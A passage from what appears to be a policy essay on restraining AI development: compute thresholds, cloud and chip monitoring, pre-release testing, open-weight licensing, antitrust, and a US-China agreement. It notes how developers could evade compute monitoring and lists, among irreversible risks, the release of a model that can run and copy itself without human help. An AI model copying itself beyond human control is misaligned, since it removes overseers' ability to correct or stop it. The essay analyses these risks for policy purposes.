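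David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks the threshold is too low. In October, when Anthropic's draft bill was circulating in Congress, he warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). On 30 November he said 10²⁵ FLOP was about one-hundredth of the compute used for the leading frontier models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). But according to Kaplan's disclosure four days later, most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the proposed threshold. Sacks's figure may still be about right for the very largest models.

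The law would cover more companies over time. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs only $14 million to $28 million at late-2026 rental prices. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

Raising the threshold would create a different problem by exempting more models. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have exempted most of the Claude models released in 2026. A threshold could instead move with the frontier, for example by covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. That would spare start-ups, but it would also exempt most laggards by design.

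Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and that better algorithms weaken the link between a threshold and a level of risk. A fixed threshold can therefore cover a growing number of harmless models while missing some dangerous ones.

A developer that further trains someone else's published model may use very little compute itself. California's 2025 law on frontier AI therefore counts the compute of the original training run as well as that of later changes. But its threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would not cover a developer that improved a model of V3's size.

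### The argument over Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan's disclosure started an argument about whether governments could enforce a slowdown by monitoring compute. The commenter backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that rely on such monitoring. One of them, Plan A, would make advances in training methods public because it assumes governments would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A assumes, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

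Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that methods developed since Fable 5 are about three times as efficient as those used to train it. If so, and if his estimate of Fable 5's compute is right, matching that model would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more. Nobody could easily hide the chips and power needed for a training run of that size.

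The disclosure weakens plans with a high threshold more than plans with a low one. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to do 10²⁴ operations, so an unmonitored cluster could not approach the limit quickly. But a treaty this strict would forbid training another V3 and require inspectors to monitor universities and small companies, which makes it much harder to pass than a law aimed at a few very large companies.

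### Chip tracking and cloud reporting

A threshold is useful only if somebody can check how much compute a developer has used. Ansari finds that the European, American and British governments have all relied on figures from the developers themselves.

Cloud companies are the easiest place to start, because they already record which chips each customer uses and for how long. In one set of tests, software that analysed power use, network traffic and chip activity recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work. Governments could also require cloud companies to verify customers' identities and raise an alert when a customer's chip-hours approach a legal limit. A customer could evade the alert by splitting the work among several cloud companies, unless those companies shared their records.

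A reporting rule can miss private developers if its threshold is too high. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on clusters with fast networking that were capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. In 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 100,000 H100s, more than three times as many as a developer needs to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 100 days. A start-up could have stayed well below the cluster threshold and still trained a model larger than most of the 2026 Claude models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

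Developers with their own chips don't appear in cloud records. Barnett recommends that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent instead, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres. He would also require that new chips work only if their location is verified. These rules would apply to a wealthy founder or a small laboratory that wanted to train in private, but not to chips people already own.

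Power monitoring could help find undeclared sites. Large training runs use a lot of electricity for weeks, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. Ansari notes that power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

Chips that count their own operations would give better evidence, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even at the fast end of that estimate, the chips would arrive too late for a slowdown in 2027.

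None of this deals with pools of home computers, although these are still far from the frontier. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or giving the task to intelligence agencies. Each of these measures would be more intrusive than checking a cloud company's bills.

### Testing before release and limits on publication

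A government that requires tests before release can apply them to any company that wants to sell to the public in its territory, however little compute the company used. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block only models that threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Most start-ups would never have a model blocked under that threshold.

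However, tests before release don't restrain a company that keeps its best model for its own research. Such a company could automate AI research, the danger that motivates *Pacing the Frontier*, without releasing anything. To address that danger, a government would need people inside the company or reporting requirements that begin during training.

Karpf doubts that Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this job without government force behind them, which bank supervisors have. He expects that evaluators who worked at Anthropic for a fraction of its employees' pay would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and its client Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. Public funding and competitive pay for the evaluators would address part of this objection, but the law would still have to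 require the company to let them in.

The test before release is the last chance to stop an open-weight model. A government could require a licence to publish the weights of models above a certain level of capability. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Reflection and Thinking Machines would have to comply because they have staff and property in the United States, but an anonymous uploader might not. One upload would defeat the rule for that model, whereas a company that trains a model illegally must keep its data centre running for months.

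### How governments could lose these powers

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided to. He identifies 15 ways they could lose that ability and rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse.

The four reversible problems are successful tampering with chip monitors, the political influence of AI companies, states' refusal of inspections, and a lack of enforcement. Governments can recover from these by changing their policies or improving their equipment. The five nearly irreversible problems are continued algorithmic progress, new kinds of AI that need far less training compute, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can run and copy itself without human help. Private developers could bring about any of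 these five without help from a state. A government that waits until its voters demand action may therefore gain the political support it lacked only when it has no practical way left to act.

The problems also make each other worse. Untracked chips matter more if better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs, or if developers can combine untracked chips through decentralised training. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Such restrictions would be hard to enforce, since researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

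He sees no reliable way to tell in advance when it will be too late, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or what a model will be able to do until it exists. He therefore recommends early measures that he thinks impose a fairly small burden: locating existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, protecting whistleblowers and perhaps placing permanent inspectors in AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear plants. His ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and small buyers who lost the right to own chips might find the burden large. But most of the measures would still be useful if he has overestimated the danger, because governments need similar information to enforce much milder rules.

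### Would a slowdown entrench the largest companies?

Critics say a slowdown among the largest AI companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). Karpf adds that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was already winning the race when he made them.

The objection that a slowdown entrenches the leaders conflicts with the fear that private laggards will undo it. If only the leaders slow down, the companies behind them gain ground. If the law sets a fixed limit on capability, those companies can catch up until they reach it. A slowdown entrenches the leaders only if it also holds the followers back, for example by freezing everyone's share of compute or requiring paperwork that only a large company can afford. The measures that best contain private laggards are also the most likely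 to entrench the leaders.

Market concentration was a problem before anyone proposed a slowdown. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* argues that the supply chain, the cost of development and the industry's belief that bigger is better already favour established companies. Without a slowdown, the leaders would still have the most chips and money. Critics should therefore compare a slowdown with the market as it is, although existing concentration doesn't excuse a law that adds to it. Legislators could reduce the harm by exempting models with no dangerous capabilities and paying for small companies' tests.

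Antitrust law makes it harder to restrain AI companies through an agreement among themselves than through a statute. The Sherman Act forbids American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by competitors to withhold better products could qualify, even if its purpose were safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's ban on competitive bidding despite its argument that low bids would lead to dangerous work. Congress could exempt an AI pact from antitrust law or set the limits itself, and a company can always slow down on its own.

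### Gold's proposal to open the weights

The July 2026 letter in defence of open weights appealed to the tradition of building on existing technology. That tradition is a good reason not to restrict ordinary open models, but a weaker reason to publish a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

The software engineer Jake Gold goes further than the letter. In *An open letter to Dario* (2026), he argues that every rule Amodei has asked for will end in regulatory capture, meaning that the regulated companies come to control the rules. He says that only the leading laboratories understand the technology well enough to help write the rules, and that each incident will add a requirement that large companies can afford and small ones can't. He instead proposes a single law requiring any model that a company offers to the public to be open-weight. Models for internal use would be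 exempt.

Gold says this would slow frontier development, presumably because a company couldn't earn back the cost of a model that anyone could run for free. It might well, since competitors that could host the same models would take much of the leaders' business. The law would also prevent the leaders from using regulation to protect their position.

The proposal might slow the leaders, but it would make private laggards harder to restrain, because it would give them every public frontier model on the day of its release. Defenders would lose the time they now have to prepare before open-weight models match closed ones, and laggards could start their own training from the best model on the market instead of one three months behind. Companies could also avoid releasing their strongest models, although Gold says that the law would leave nothing "to game or dodge". They could keep those models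 for internal research or, depending on how the law defined the public, sell them to selected customers, much as Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

### When the private problem becomes a diplomatic one

Congress could bind Amazon, Meta, SpaceX and every start-up in California with one statute. The private laggards closest to the frontier would then be in China, and restraining them would depend on diplomacy. Among open-weight developers, the closest is already Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is nearer the frontier than Amazon's Ergo, so stopping Amazon from publishing Ergo would not have changed how far the best open-weight model lags.

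The United States can restrict the use of Chinese models at home. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were good, cheap and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's November article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

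Under a ban like this, Moonshot would lose some customers and perhaps some investors. It could still train its next model, and anyone outside those sectors could still download it. The chairs also want the country to build up American open models. That would reduce dependence on China, but it would put more open-weight publishers close behind the American leaders. If the government were also trying to control the pace of frontier development, it would be helping the laggards it needed to restrain.

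The Chinese government could restrain Moonshot much more easily than the US government could. Chinese officials already review models before release and have authority over the company's staff, data centres and domestic investors. A single agreement with China could cover Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, so the United States would have to persuade one government instead of four companies.

That government would want something in return, most obviously proof that American companies were holding back too. Barnett expects the hardest disputes to be over military sites, where neither side wants foreign inspectors. Satellite images, power records and chip sales records could replace some inspections. Barnett also warns that an agreement will be harder to reach if advanced AI development spreads to more countries, or if fewer countries align themselves with either power. There are early signs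 that countries want more independence. Axios reports that the European Union stressed the importance of digital sovereignty after Washington's action against Anthropic, and that an official from the United Arab Emirates described his country's goal as "strategic autonomy".

A Chinese company that secretly trained a model forbidden by an agreement would still be a private laggard if Beijing investigated and stopped it. If Beijing knew about the training and protected the company, the United States would be dealing with a rival state.
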